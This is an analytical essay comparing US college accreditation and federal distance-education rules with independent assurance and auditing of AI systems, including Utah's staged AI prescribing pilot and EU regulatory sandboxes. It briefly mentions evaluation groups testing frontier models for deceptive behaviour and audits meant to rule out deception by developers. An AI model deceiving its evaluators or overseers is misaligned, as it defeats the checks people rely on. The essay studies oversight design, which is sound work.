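# What College Accreditation Teaches About Third-Party Assurance of AI

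## How college accreditation works and how AI assurance compares

In the United States, private associations accredit colleges by judging whether they meet an acceptable standard. Students can use federal grants and loans only at accredited colleges, so losing accreditation would threaten the survival of most colleges. AI assurance is the independent checking of claims about an AI system or its developer, for the benefit of people who rely on those claims. It is much newer, and the people designing it have to settle questions that accreditors have argued over for a century: who does the checking, who pays for it, who checks the checkers, and how long an approval remains valid once the college or AI system begins to change. The last question became pressing for accreditors from the 1990s, when colleges they had approved based on their campus programs began to offer degrees online.

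College accreditation and AI assurance both exist to assess what outsiders cannot easily judge for themselves. Veterans Education Success, an advocacy group for student veterans, classes education as what economists call a credence good, meaning that buyers cannot properly judge its quality even after using it. A degree is supposed to pay off over decades, and a graduate who does badly may never learn whether the college was at fault. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that many of the details needed to judge claims about AI safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, so publishing more information is not enough for outsiders to know whom to trust.

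### The three-part system of oversight

American colleges run themselves with considerable independence, and states supervise them to varying degrees, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *History and Context of Accreditation in the United States*. No federal ministry controls their quality. Instead, three parties that officials call the triad share the oversight.

A college needs a license from a state to operate. *Beyond Standards*, a study by the non-profit research group Ithaka S+R, lists both the license and accreditation among the conditions for federal student aid.

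Accreditors are private, typically non-profit bodies that judge quality by standards they each write themselves. An institutional accreditor examines a whole college, while a programmatic accreditor examines one course of study, such as nursing or law. The Council for Higher Education Accreditation, a private body that reviews accreditors, counted about 89 accreditors across both types (CHEA (2024)). According to Ithaka S+R's *Understanding the Federal Role in Higher Education Accreditation*, 38 institutional accreditors had federal approval in 2024 and oversaw about 5,000 colleges. Seven of them, which once divided the country by region, covered 95.6 percent of degree-seeking students. Four national accreditors covered most of the rest, leaving roughly 200,000 students for the other 27.

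The U.S. Department of Education oversees the accreditors and controls the money, but it does not accredit colleges itself. It "recognises" accreditors that it considers reliable authorities on educational quality and sets the scope of activity that each recognition covers, according to its *Overview of Accreditation in the United States*. An accreditor must apply for recognition. Department staff examine the application, an advisory committee gives its view, and a senior official decides. The Department must repeat this process at least every five years, according to its *Federal Recognition Process for Accrediting Agencies*.

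The U.S. Department of Education's August 2026 proposed rule, *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), puts Pell Grants (the main federal grants for poorer students) and federal loans at more than $100 billion a year. Ithaka S+R, which also counts subsidised campus jobs, puts the total at $120.8 billion for 9.9 million students in 2024. If the Department withdraws an accreditor's recognition, every college that depends on that accreditor loses access to this money.

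Federal law requires accreditors to examine student achievement, curricula, faculty, facilities, finances, recruitment and student complaints, among other subjects, but mostly lets them decide what is good enough in each. Ithaka S+R's *Regional Accreditation Standards*, which compares accreditors' handbooks, found one accreditor with 18 standards and another with 182.

### One accreditation cycle

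The New England Commission of Higher Education (NECHE), which oversees about 200 colleges, publishes enough of its procedure for readers to follow a review from start to finish. Each college must have a comprehensive evaluation at least every ten years. NECHE's *Institution Reports & Evaluations* describes its three parts: the college studies itself, a team of peers visits, and the commission decides.

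The sample timetable in NECHE's *Visiting Team Resource Guide* (2025) starts two years before the visit, with a letter to the college and an invitation to a workshop on self-study. About a year before the visit, NECHE's staff appoint the head of the visiting team, after the college's president reviews the choice. Meanwhile, the college writes its self-study, an account of how, and how well, it meets each standard. The narrative alone is 75 to 100 pages long. NECHE's staff read a draft, and the college submits the final version six weeks before the visit.

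The visitors are faculty members and administrators from comparable colleges. In the guide's sample visit, eight visitors work from Sunday afternoon to Wednesday noon. They meet trustees, student leaders and faculty leaders, review syllabuses and other documents, and hold open meetings that the president and deans are expected not to attend. Each visitor is responsible for particular standards. In the sample, distance education is an additional item and is assigned to a dean of nursing because the college is planning an online nursing degree. The team drafts its report before leaving town because its members have to return to their own jobs.

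Four weeks after the visit, the head of the team circulates a full draft to the team and NECHE's staff. The college receives the draft at six weeks so that it can correct errors of fact. The final report and a confidential recommendation to the commission are due at nine weeks, and the college's formal response is due at about twelve. In the next semester, the commissioners read the file, meet the college's president and vote. The process takes about two and a half years from the first letter to the decision.

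NECHE continues to monitor colleges during the ten years between full reviews. Every college files an annual report, and NECHE's *Procedures for Interim Reports* (2026) call for a longer one, typically in the fifth year. The commission can also ask for a progress report or send a small team to look into one problem. A change that significantly alters the college, such as a new branch campus, needs separate approval because the existing accreditation does not automatically extend to it. Other accreditors follow much the same pattern on different schedules. MSCHE, the accreditor for the Middle States, sets the interval between full reviews at eight years in its *Self-Study Guide for Institutions in 2023 SSI*.

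Accreditation relies heavily on the college's own description of itself. NECHE trains its visitors to "validate the self-study in light of the institution's mission". Visitors also ask their own questions, but the college has framed the subject before they arrive. The college also keeps some control over what the public learns, because reports to the commission are confidential and NECHE only encourages colleges to release them.

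### Who pays accreditors and who governs them

Colleges fund their accreditors and supply most of the reviewers. Ithaka S+R reports that accreditors get most of their money from dues paid by the colleges they accredit and fees paid by colleges under review. The reviewers who visit a college are volunteers, usually from other colleges with the same accreditor, and so are the members of the panel that makes the final decision. At the New England Commission of Higher Education (NECHE), the college under review also pays for the visitors' hotel rooms and meals.

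Federal regulations put some limits on this. *Department of Education, Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization (AIM)* (2026), a memo by the Washington consultancy Penn Hill Group, sets out the rules as they stood that August. At least one in seven members of the deciding body must represent the public. A commission of 21 would therefore need at least three public members, and the other 18 could all come from colleges. An accreditor must also set its own budget and collect its dues separately from those of any related trade or membership association.

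Federal law will stop requiring peer review and self-study in July 2027, though accreditors may keep both practices. The August draft of the rule dropped both requirements, and Spitalniak (2026) reported in *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* that the Department issued the final rule in October with "no substantive changes".

### How voluntary associations came to control public money

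American accreditation started with high schools. Veterans Education Success traces it to 1871, when the University of Michigan began inspecting schools in its state because it had no dependable way to tell which applicants were ready for university. A faculty member visited each year to review the buildings, curriculum and teaching. If a school passed, the university admitted its graduates automatically on the principal's recommendation. The University of Wisconsin copied the scheme in 1877 and called it "certification"; by the early 1900s people called it "accreditation".

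Under that scheme, the university relied on the inspection results, so it had good reason to want honest inspections, and it paid for them. But it found the work expensive, and the schools and their towns found the verdicts arbitrary. Universities gave up the practice in the 1930s, and state education authorities took over.

Colleges had adapted the method to themselves long before then. Diploma mills were selling degrees to anyone who paid, and serious colleges wanted to distinguish themselves. Colleges in New England formed an association in 1885, followed by the Middle States in 1887 and the North Central and Southern associations in 1895. By 1924 a Western association had completed coverage of the country. Under the adapted method, colleges judged one another, and the students and employers who relied on the verdicts had no part in reaching them.

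The federal government once tried to rate colleges itself. In 1911 Kendrick Babcock of the federal Bureau of Education sorted colleges by how well their graduates coped with postgraduate study. The list caused a political furore before it was published. President Taft ordered the Bureau to withhold it, and President Wilson declined to reverse the order. From then on the Bureau limited itself to publishing a directory of colleges that accreditors or state bodies had approved, along with any college whose credits three fully accredited colleges would accept. Other federal agencies, including the Civil Service Commission, used the directory to tell real colleges from fake ones.

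When Congress began to spend heavily on higher education after the Second World War, a list of accredited colleges already existed. Ithaka S+R traces the federal role in accreditation to the GI Bill of 1952, which paid for the education of Korean War veterans. The Higher Education Act of 1965 then made accreditors recognized by the Department responsible for overseeing the academic quality of colleges where students spend federal aid.

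Veterans Education Success says accreditation's early success impressed federal policymakers so much that they saw no need for a system of their own. That may be right, though it is hard to separate accreditors' effect on American universities from everything else that happened to those universities in the same decades. The Babcock affair suggests that officials also relied on somebody else's list to avoid the political trouble of ranking colleges themselves. Federal reliance made accreditation a practical necessity for most colleges, though it remains voluntary by law. Veterans Education Success argues that this gives colleges a motive to be evasive in a process that depends on their telling the truth about themselves.

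### Two vocabularies

College accreditation and AI assurance use conflicting terms. ISO/IEC 17000, the international vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification, defines certification as an independent body's statement that a product, process, system or person meets stated requirements. It reserves "accreditation" for a statement that the independent body itself is competent and impartial enough for the work. In those terms, an American college accreditor is a certification body that certifies colleges, and the Education Department's recognition of the accreditor is the closest equivalent to accreditation.

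College accreditation closely resembles the certification of management systems, but the two differ on giving advice. International rules forbid certifiers to advise clients on building the management systems they will certify. American accreditors treat improvement as half their purpose, and NECHE's staff comment on a draft of the document that visitors later check.

Writers on AI have not settled on one usage either. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, proposed that somebody might "certify" the organisations that provide AI assurance, which international usage would call accreditation. Brundage and colleagues follow international usage in calling for an "accreditation program" for auditors, but refer to "tiered certifications" within it. To tell which kind of approval is meant, readers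 can ask whether the approved party is an assessor or somebody an assessor checks.

### Who does AI assurance in 2026

Three kinds of organisation do this work or propose to. Certifiers of management systems, the most conventional kind, check a company against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation governs its use and development of AI. ISO published the standard in December 2023. A certifier checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed its risks and reviewed its own performance. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, oversee the certifiers, so this part of AI assurance already has all the layers that college accreditation has. However, the certificate covers only the company's procedures and does not establish that any particular model is safe.

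Evaluation groups such as METR and Apollo Research test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception. Their position is weaker than an accreditor's. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff of both groups, write that most outside assessments use only public information and public products. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a one-off contract whose terms the public rarely sees, and it can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work and whether the results are published.

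Frontier AI auditing is so far mostly a proposal. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to verify developers' safety and security claims with deep access to non-public information. They count general-purpose systems as "frontier" if they are no more than a year behind the best. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, based on how much the auditor takes on trust. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice. At level 2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public material, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

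Under this plan, as in institutional accreditation, the auditor examines the whole organisation and the company gets a chance to correct errors of fact. The plan differs from accreditation in who frames the inquiry. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria, whereas NECHE's visitors begin from the college's self-study. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. This body would be modelled on the board that oversees the accountants of American listed companies.

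| Layer | US colleges | Term in international standards | AI counterpart in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed party | College | Client | AI developer or deployer, or one of its systems |
| Assessor | Accreditor, which grants "accreditation" | Certification body, which grants "certification" | Management-system certifier, evaluation group, proposed frontier auditor |
| Overseer of assessors | Education Department, which grants "recognition" | Accreditation body, which grants "accreditation" | National accreditation bodies for certifiers; a proposed "auditor of auditors" for frontier auditors |
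| Party relying on the result | Students, taxpayers, employers, other colleges | Users of the certificate | Customers, insurers, investors, governments, the public |

### Where the comparison is weak

The bottom row of the table understates the largest difference. An accreditor's approval gives a college access to federal money, while most AI assurance brings developers no comparable benefit. A developer that turns an auditor away may lose some customers or pay more for insurance, but it does not lose most of its revenue overnight. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and look for substitutes, chiefly audit requirements in government purchasing and clearer insurance cover for AI risks. For now, AI assurance is closer to college accreditation before 1952, when approval was mainly a mark of standing among peers. Assessors therefore have less leverage, but developers may also have less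 reason to evade scrutiny, if Veterans Education Success are right that the link to federal money gave colleges their motive for evasion.

The number of organizations being assessed also matters. NECHE can draw visitors from about 200 member colleges, most of which do not compete fiercely with a college a few states away. Only a few companies build frontier AI, so a peer reviewer would be a rival's employee looking at the company's most valuable secrets. NECHE is also less financially dependent on any one member. It would lose about half a percent of its members if one college left, while an auditor with five frontier clients would lose a fifth of them if one left, and would be aware of that risk when writing its report. The comparison works better for ordinary businesses that deploy AI systems, because there are enough of them to support a real market in assessors.

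AI systems also change faster than colleges. A college that passes its review in 2026 will be mostly the same in 2028, while Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit finding about an AI system can become misleading "within days or weeks" as a developer alters the model or the software around it, or as people use it in new ways. NECHE's review takes longer from first letter to vote than many AI products stay on the market. A company's governance and safety culture change more slowly, so Brundage and colleagues would still examine them periodically, much as an accreditor would. They would add reviews after a major release or a serious incident, and automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest.

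An AI product may also harm people other than its buyer. A worthless degree mostly hurts the student who enrolled and the taxpayers who helped pay for it. Both are in some sense parties to the arrangement, and the student could in principle have read the accreditor's findings and gone elsewhere. An AI system that helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers harms patients who never chose the system and had no reason to look up its certificate. The difference is one of degree, since a badly trained nurse also endangers patients, and programmatic accreditors and state licensing boards exist partly for that reason. But an AI assessor who serves the buyer faithfully and tells the buyer everything can still overlook the people who could be harmed most.

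## Deciding whether to ban, trial or admit a new delivery mode

Congress has given three different answers on whether students may spend federal aid on courses taught at a distance. In 1992 it cut off aid to colleges that taught mostly by correspondence, and the law's broad wording also covered colleges that taught mostly online. In 1999 it began a trial that let a small, supervised group of colleges exceed the limit on distance teaching. In 2006 it removed the limit for online courses. Anyone considering a new deployment mode for AI has much the same options. The trial is the most useful part of the American record, because the government published figures for each participant.

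### Correspondence schools and the case for a ban

Correspondence schools mailed lessons to students, who studied alone and mailed back their work for grading. Congress first let veterans spend their education benefits on these courses in December 1945. *The Cautionary Tale of Correspondence Schools* (Whitman, 2018) traces the spending from then on. Whitman wrote it for the think tank New America and argues for strict regulation, but many of the most damaging figures come from government inquiries. Of the 286,000 veterans who trained by correspondence in the early years of the scheme, 10.7 percent finished. Federal auditors found in 1972 that three-quarters of veterans did not complete their courses, and that only 6 percent of those sampled found work in the field.

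The schools could profit when students dropped out, because they took tuition in advance, often from government-backed loans, and then had less work to grade. In 1970 the Famous Writers School had 65,000 students and 55 instructors. If every student had done the required work, each instructor would have had nearly 10,000 assignments a year to mark, but about 90 percent of students dropped out. Advance Schools, a Chicago company that taught trades such as car repair, grew from 2,700 students in 1969 to 80,000 in 1974. At its peak it employed 1,400 salespeople and about 35 instructors. It filed for bankruptcy in 1975.

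Accreditation did little to stop this. Fewer than 160 home-study schools were accredited, but they taught nearly 1.5 million of the country's roughly two million correspondence students. The Famous Writers School was accredited. After a magazine exposed its methods, it began letting students pay for lessons as they completed them. According to Whitman, this angered its accreditor, the National Home Study Council, which favored long contracts, and the Council ended the school's accreditation in 1972.

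Congress tried narrower measures before it settled on a ban. It required refunds and a cooling-off period for veterans. In 1974 it required at least half of those who completed a career course to have found work in their field. The Veterans Administration then let schools choose which graduates to exclude, and only 2.7 percent of the programs that reported figures fell short. By 1991 the Education Secretary, Lamar Alexander, supported ending federal aid for correspondence courses.

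### How the 50 percent rules worked

*Distance Education and Title IV of the Higher Education Act*, by the congressional researchers Kuenzi, Skinner and Smole (2005), explains in detail the three tests set by the 1992 law. A college's students lost access to federal aid if more than half of its courses were correspondence courses, or if half or more of its students were taking such courses. Under the third test, a course taught by television or computer counted as a correspondence course if distance courses of all kinds made up at least half of what the college offered, or if fewer than half of the college's programs led to degrees.

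The result was a sharp cutoff. A degree-granting college with 100 courses, 49 of them online, could treat all 49 as ordinary courses. If it moved two more online, the law treated all 51 as correspondence courses and the college lost its aid.

The limits intended to shut out correspondence mills also treated similar colleges very differently, depending partly on how each arranged its catalog. The University of Phoenix, a large for-profit college, could enroll any number of online students if it offered one more course on site than at a distance, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Second Report to Congress on the Distance Education Demonstration Program* (2003). The University of Maryland University College, a public institution for adult students, had more certificate programs than degree programs, so it would lose its aid once more than half of its students took online courses.

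Few colleges had reached the limit a decade later. Ashby (2002) told the Senate on behalf of Congress's audit office, in *Growth in Distance Education Programs and Implications for Federal Education Policy*, that about 20 of more than 6,000 eligible institutions were over the limit or might soon be. That count leaves out any college that held back its online courses to stay under the limit.

### The supervised trial

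Congress authorized the Distance Education Demonstration Program in 1998 to see what would happen if some colleges could ignore the limits. The U.S. Department of Education's *Report to Congress on the Distance Education Demonstration Programs* (2001) describes how the department chose them. Officials rejected three of the 42 applicants for weak finances or administration, and four expert readers scored each of the others. The 15 initial participants included state systems and consortia, so the trial covered 111 institutions when it began in July 1999. Department staff visited every participant at least once in the first 18 months. Nine more participants joined in 2001 and five in 2003, but some left, and there were 24 by 2005.

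Online enrollment rose quickly. The U.S. Department of Education's *Third Report to Congress on the Distance Education Demonstration Program* (2005) gives figures for eight participants that reported every year. Their combined distance enrollment rose from 7,930 students in 1998–99 to 63,350 in 2003–04. Three of them, the Maryland college and the for-profit colleges Kaplan and Capella, accounted for 70 percent of the increase. Kaplan's enrollment rose from 12 students to 12,127.

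One participant, a for-profit California college called Masters Institute, grew from 235 distance students to 1,274 in a year, and the Department removed it from the program for mishandling federal aid. Officials concluded that rapid growth, and the need for capital it brings, could be a warning sign. This is plausible but rests on one case. Two other participants grew by a larger percentage that year, and the Maryland college added more than three times as many students, yet all three stayed in the program.

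The Department also compared loan default rates. Of 41 institutions in the trial, 26 were below the average for their type of college and 15 were above it. Officials saw no sign of a link between distance education and default. They concluded that the risk to federal money depended more on "the integrity of the institution" than on how it taught, and they asked Congress to abolish the 50 percent rules, which they estimated would cost $697 million over ten years.

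Accreditors had already begun to approve wholly online colleges. Jones International University, a for-profit college that taught only over the internet, won full accreditation in 1999 from the Higher Learning Commission, a regional accreditor, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *Project Descriptions*. Its students had no federal aid until January 2004, a month after it joined the trial, so for more than four years an accreditor vouched for a college that the government would not fund. Jones also replaced its fully flexible calendar with standard terms to take part in the aid system, so the trial tested a more conventional version of its teaching than the college had designed.

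Some professors objected to distance education altogether. David Noble of York University in Toronto, whose essays on the subject were titled *Digital Diploma Mills*, argued that it encouraged the commercialization of universities and threatened the rights of faculty, including their rights over their own course materials. The trial could not settle that dispute, because the data that the U.S. Department of Education listed for its first report covered courses, enrollment, retention and student surveys, but not effects on faculty.

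### Was the risk in the institution or the delivery mode?

In 2003 the Department concluded from the trial that a college's finances and administration mattered more than its delivery mode. The trial could not support so general a conclusion. The Department had tried to screen out applicants that were weak in either respect, so it had little chance to see what a weak college would do with an online program. By 2005 officials had reworded the conclusion to refer to "integrity", which they had not measured.

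Few participants were testing the rules in any case. All 15 initial participants received a waiver of the 50 percent rules, but only Western Governors University, which ran no campus programs, needed one at the start. Seven participants depended on the waivers in 2003, when the U.S. Department of Education reported that it had found no harm from them, and twelve did by 2005. The University of Phoenix, which had by far the most distance students in the trial, never needed a waiver. The Department had no comparison group of similar colleges outside the trial, and most participants could not supply consistent retention figures for online and campus students.

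The default figures are also weaker evidence than they appear. A cohort default rate is the share of borrowers starting repayment in one fiscal year who default before the end of the next. It covers the whole college, so it cannot separate online students from those on campus. Kaplan's rate was 15.5 percent, while for-profit colleges averaged 8.7 percent. The U.S. Department of Education attributed most of that to Kaplan's campus students but gave no separate rates. The latest figures covered people who began repaying in fiscal 2002, too early to include most of the students who enrolled during the boom. The table also left out Masters Institute and the colleges that had quit the trial. Rates rose at 20 of the 41 institutions between 2001 and 2002, while the average fell in every sector.

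Participants also had reasons to behave well that later entrants would not share. Officials were visiting them, their waivers were temporary, and many wanted the rules abolished. The U.S. Department of Education had warned in 2001 that colleges would need outside capital to build online programs, and that the search for profit would increasingly drive their decisions. But its list of data also left out recruiting, where that pressure was likely to show first. In January 2005, three months before the Department's final conclusions, the television program *60 Minutes* ran a damaging report on the Career Education Corporation. The company owned American InterContinental University, a participant whose distance enrollment had risen from 30 to 15,000 in three years.

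The Department's view still has some merit, because abuse had never been confined to correspondence schools. Whitman cites an official estimate that only 20 percent of the 1.7 million veterans who attended for-profit schools after the Second World War completed their courses. That is better than the 10.7 percent for correspondence courses, but still too low to make a good case for classroom teaching. Many of the abuses of the 1980s also took place at for-profit vocational schools, which suggests that easy federal money and weak supervision caused much of the abuse, whatever the delivery mode.

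But the two explanations can both be true. A dishonest college that teaches in classrooms needs more buildings before it can enroll thousands more students, whereas an online college mostly needs recruiters and server space. Even if the delivery mode has no effect on whether a college is honest, it can greatly increase the number of students a dishonest one enrolls before its accreditor's next visit. Advance Schools, which taught by mail, expanded thirtyfold in about five years. Finding that the risk lies in the institution is therefore a reason to screen institutions more carefully when a fast-growing mode opens to everyone.

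### What happened after Congress lifted the limits

In 2001 the House passed a bill that would have exempted a college from the 50 percent rules if its default rate had stayed below 10 percent for three years and the Education Secretary did not object. Ashby described the bill to the Senate in 2002 and warned that loosening the rules without adequate controls could lead to more fraud. The bill never became law. Based on the default rates the Department later published for 2000 to 2002, the University of Phoenix would have met the default-rate condition and Kaplan would not have.

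Instead, Congress abolished the limits for online courses but kept them for correspondence courses, in a budget act signed by President Bush in February 2006. Colleges still needed accreditation and had to meet the general conditions for federal aid. Online courses also had to offer regular and substantive interaction with an instructor, under a test Congress added in 2008. But new entrants did not have to go through the expert review and close supervision that the trial had required.

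The change allowed companies such as the Education Management Corporation, which ran a chain of art colleges and had not taken part in the trial, to expand online. Whitman reports that the corporation had 4,600 fully online students in 2006. Three private equity firms bought it for $3.4 billion that March, and by 2010 it had 42,000 online students. Former insiders alleged that it paid recruiters according to how many students they signed up, which federal law forbids. The company denied this, and in 2015 agreed to a $95.5 million settlement with the federal government without admitting guilt.

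It is harder to say how much of the national growth came from the change in the law, because the published counts of online students measure different things.

| Count | Period | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 1999–2000 | Students who took at least one distance course by electronic means | Ashby |
| 3.1 million | 2000–01 | Enrollments in distance courses, counting a student again for each course | Kuenzi and colleagues |
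| Fewer than 50,000 | 2003 | Students in exclusively online programs nationwide | Whitman |
| 286,754 | 2003–04 | Students in distance programs at 15 trial participants | Sum of figures from the U.S. Department of Education |
| 435,000 | Start of 2008–09 | Students in exclusively online programs at 11 for-profit companies | Whitman |

The two largest numbers are compatible because a student who took three online courses counts once toward the 1.5 million and three times toward the 3.1 million. Neither number measures how many people were studying for a whole degree online.

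The figure of fewer than 50,000 is probably wrong. The University of Phoenix alone reported 130,960 students in its distance programs in 2002–03, and no difference in definitions seems large enough to explain the gap. The figure matters because Whitman argues that lifting the limits "sparked an explosion" in online for-profit programs within months. The 435,000 students of 2008 look like an explosion when compared with 50,000, but there were already 286,754 at just 15 trial participants four years earlier, which makes the 2008 total look more like the continuation of a boom that had started under the old rules. The repeal mattered most to colleges that wanted to teach entirely online, and to investors who could now build a business without maintaining a matching catalog of campus courses.

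### Staged trials of AI in Utah and the EU

Utah is running a trial of AI prescribing in which physician supervision decreases in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (*Becker's Hospital Review*, October 2026) reports that an AI system from Nolla Health may prescribe for acne without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and after that they check a sample each week.

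This pilot improves on the college trial by having a physician assess the same patient for each of the AI's early decisions, a comparison the Education Department never had. The short list of mild treatments also limits the harm from any single mistake.

The thresholds of 100 and 500 patients are still small for detecting rare errors. If the system made a dangerous choice for one patient in 200, it would have a 61 percent chance of making none among the first 100 patients and an 8 percent chance of making none among the first 500. At a rate of one in 1,000, the chance of seeing none among 500 would be 61 percent. A clean record at patient 100 would justify less supervision of acne creams, where a mistake is usually easy to put right, but not of drugs that can kill. The number of patients also should not be the only test. If physicians had to overrule the AI 15 times in the first 100 cases,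 they should presumably go on approving each prescription.

The EU's AI Act (2024) makes trials a standing part of the law through "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company develops and tests an AI system under an authority's supervision for a limited time before putting it on the market. The company and the authority agree on a plan in advance. A company that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines, though it remains liable for damage to others. The authority can suspend the testing if serious risks emerge that can't be adequately reduced. When the testing ends, the authority writes an exit report on the results, which the company can use to speed up its formal assessment.

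Companies apply to join a sandbox, as colleges did with the trial, so the ones inside may be more careful than those outside. This does little harm when an exit report is used as evidence only about the system it covers. But it would be a mistake to treat a run of good exit reports as proof that an entire class of AI systems needs less checking, which is close to what the Education Department did with online colleges. Outsiders may also struggle to test such a claim, because an exit report becomes public only if both the company and the authority agree. They can see the weaknesses of the college trial today largely because the Department published its tables.

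### What a trial must record before general admission

A trial meant to justify opening a mode to everyone needs a record of who applied, who was refused and why. Without it, nobody can judge how closely the participants resemble the organizations that will enter later. The record should also identify which participants depend on the relaxed rule. In Utah, that would mean reporting separately on prescriptions that no physician approved in advance, since only those test the AI acting alone.

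The comparison has to be settled before the trial begins, using the same definitions for everyone. The Education Department asked for retention figures and received too many incompatible versions to use. The organizers of an AI prescribing trial could decide at the outset to compare the system with physicians treating similar patients, on measures such as wrong diagnoses, missed allergies and side effects. Participants that drop out or are expelled must stay in the results. Each result also needs to identify the version of the AI system that produced it, because 500 prescriptions spread over five versions may amount to only 100 for each.

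The length of a trial is harder to set. Student loans took years to go bad, while some harms from AI appear within minutes and others, such as those from mistaking a cancer for a rash, may take months. The trial should follow people until the slowest serious harm it is meant to detect would have appeared, even if that delays the decision. If officials cannot wait, they can admit the mode provisionally and set in advance the rate of harm at which they will restrict it again.

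Finally, the record should cover the safeguards: how often supervisors stepped in, what they corrected, how much their work cost and whether they could have done it for fifty times as many cases. Those answers determine what the trial has shown to be safe. If the Utah pilot succeeds while limited to a short list of creams, with physicians checking a sample every week, its results will support admitting AI prescribers that keep to a similar list and pay for similar checks. A company that wants to drop either condition would need a new trial.

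## Defining what counts as acceptable delivery

After 2006, a college's access to federal aid could depend on whether its courses counted as online or correspondence courses, because Congress had lifted the limits only for online courses. Technology alone couldn't distinguish the two, since a correspondence school could email its lessons and a good online course might include long stretches of solitary reading. Drafters needed a definition that would exclude correspondence schools without excluding such online courses. Drafters of AI rules that require a human to take part in a decision face a similar problem, because a company can often satisfy the wording by paying somebody to click "approve".

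### From token emails to a legal test

The internet makes interactive teaching possible, but a college can save money by not providing it. For-profit colleges had argued that the internet made the old worries obsolete. New America's *After Intervention* reports that in 2001 their trade association's witness told a House subcommittee that the limits ignored the interactive teaching methods developed for the internet.

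The U.S. Department of Education saw this problem before Congress changed the law. In its 2005 report on the distance-education trial, it warned that a correspondence school could qualify for full aid by adding a few emails between students and a grader, who might know nothing about the subject, or perhaps just by posting course notes on a website. The existing definition only listed technologies, such as television and computer transmission, and the department expected "nearly every correspondence school in the nation" to add email or web pages if that definition stayed. It proposed keeping a list of technologies but also requiring courses to use them to support "regular and substantive interaction" between students and the instructor, either live or with a delay.

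The Department put this test into its regulations in August 2006. According to *Regular and Substantive Interaction in Distance Education Programs*, a short history of the rule, Congress wrote nearly the same words into the Higher Education Act in 2008. Neither the Department nor Congress defined "regular", "substantive" or "instructor". In 2014 the Department issued guidance on competency-based education, in which students advance by proving what they can do rather than by spending a set time in class. Under that guidance, the interaction could not be "wholly optional or initiated primarily by the student", and the staff providing it had to meet the accreditor's standards for teaching the subject.

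### The current test

The Department finally defined the terms in a regulation, explained in the U.S. Department of Education's *Distance Education and Innovation* (2020), that took effect in July 2021. A course now counts as distance education if it meets these conditions:

- The college uses the internet, broadcasting, audio conferencing or certain other media to teach students who are separated from their instructors, and to support regular and substantive interaction with them, live or delayed.
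- The instructors are responsible for delivering the content and meet the accreditor's qualifications for teaching.
- The interaction engages students in teaching, learning and assessment, and includes at least two of five activities: direct instruction, feedback on coursework, information or answers about the content, group discussion of the content, or another teaching activity that the accreditor has approved.
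- Students have opportunities for this interaction on a predictable schedule that suits the length and content of the course.
- The college monitors each student's engagement and success, and an instructor must step in promptly when the monitoring shows a need or the student asks for help.

According to *Regular and Substantive Interaction*, a university guide for teachers, a live video lecture counts, but a recorded one probably does not.

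The Department refused to say how often interaction must happen. The negotiators who helped draft the rule had argued that any fixed interval would be too rigid for some courses or too complicated to write. The Department also required colleges to provide only an "opportunity" for interaction, because they cannot force students to turn up. One commenter warned that the word "opportunity" would blur the line with correspondence courses and asked the Department to delete it. The Department kept it, partly so that colleges could prove compliance from a program's design without documenting every contact.

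This leaves some room for token compliance. A college could schedule a weekly video session that nobody attends and have an instructor write two lines on each assignment. The duty to monitor students is the main protection against this, because it makes an instructor responsible for noticing which students never attend.

The regulation also lets accreditors add to the list of substantive activities and decide who is qualified to teach. Their standards may soon vary more. Dowd (2026), writing when the Department's new accreditation rule was still a proposal, notes that officials meant it to give accreditors and colleges more flexibility, which could extend to new ways of delivering courses.

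### What accreditors carried over from the campus

Accreditors began adapting their standards years before the federal test existed. In 2001 the regional accreditors agreed on joint guidelines for degrees offered electronically. Many existing requirements carried over directly, so an online program still had to fit the college's mission, follow a coherent curriculum, employ qualified faculty and produce evidence that students were learning.

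Other requirements had implicitly depended on a campus. Students there could walk into the library or an adviser's office, and a proctor could see who was taking an exam. The accreditors told colleges to assume that online students would never be on campus, so colleges had to provide advising, tutoring, library services and technical help remotely, and firmly verify students' identities at exams. They also expected colleges to design interaction into their courses. When the Department proposed its test in 2005, it cited the emphasis on interaction in quality standards for online education.

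Federal rules about time were harder to apply online. Many vocational programs measure progress in clock hours, each of which requires at least 50 minutes of instruction or supervised activity in a 60-minute period. On campus, a teacher could track those hours by taking attendance. In 2020 the U.S. Department of Education first proposed to count online clock hours only when classes were live. It then agreed to count work done at any time of day, provided that software could record how long each student actively took part. One commenter objected that time in a seat was a poor measure of learning, especially when software could adapt to each student. The Department replied that many licensing rules still used clock hours, which left the objection largely unanswered.

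Accreditors were slower to check whether courses met the federal interaction test. In 2015 the Department's Inspector General found that the Higher Learning Commission's oversight of competency-based programs was inadequate on this point. A 2016 audit found that the Western Association of Schools and Colleges needed procedures for evaluating interaction because it could not reliably identify correspondence programs. *Regular and Substantive Interaction in Distance Education Programs* describes both audits. An accreditor's listing of a program as "distance education" was therefore weak evidence that the program met the legal definition.

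### The audit of Western Governors University

The best-known dispute over the test involved Western Governors University (WGU), a non-profit online university that 19 state governors founded in 1997. WGU's students work at their own pace and pass a course once they pass its assessments. WGU divides the traditional professor's job among several kinds of staff. Student mentors phone students every week or two to advise and encourage them. Course mentors know the subject and help students who need it, while evaluators mark assignments. Product managers and council members develop and approve the curriculum, and generally don't meet students. WGU's accreditor, the Northwest Commission on Colleges and Universities, counted all of them as faculty.

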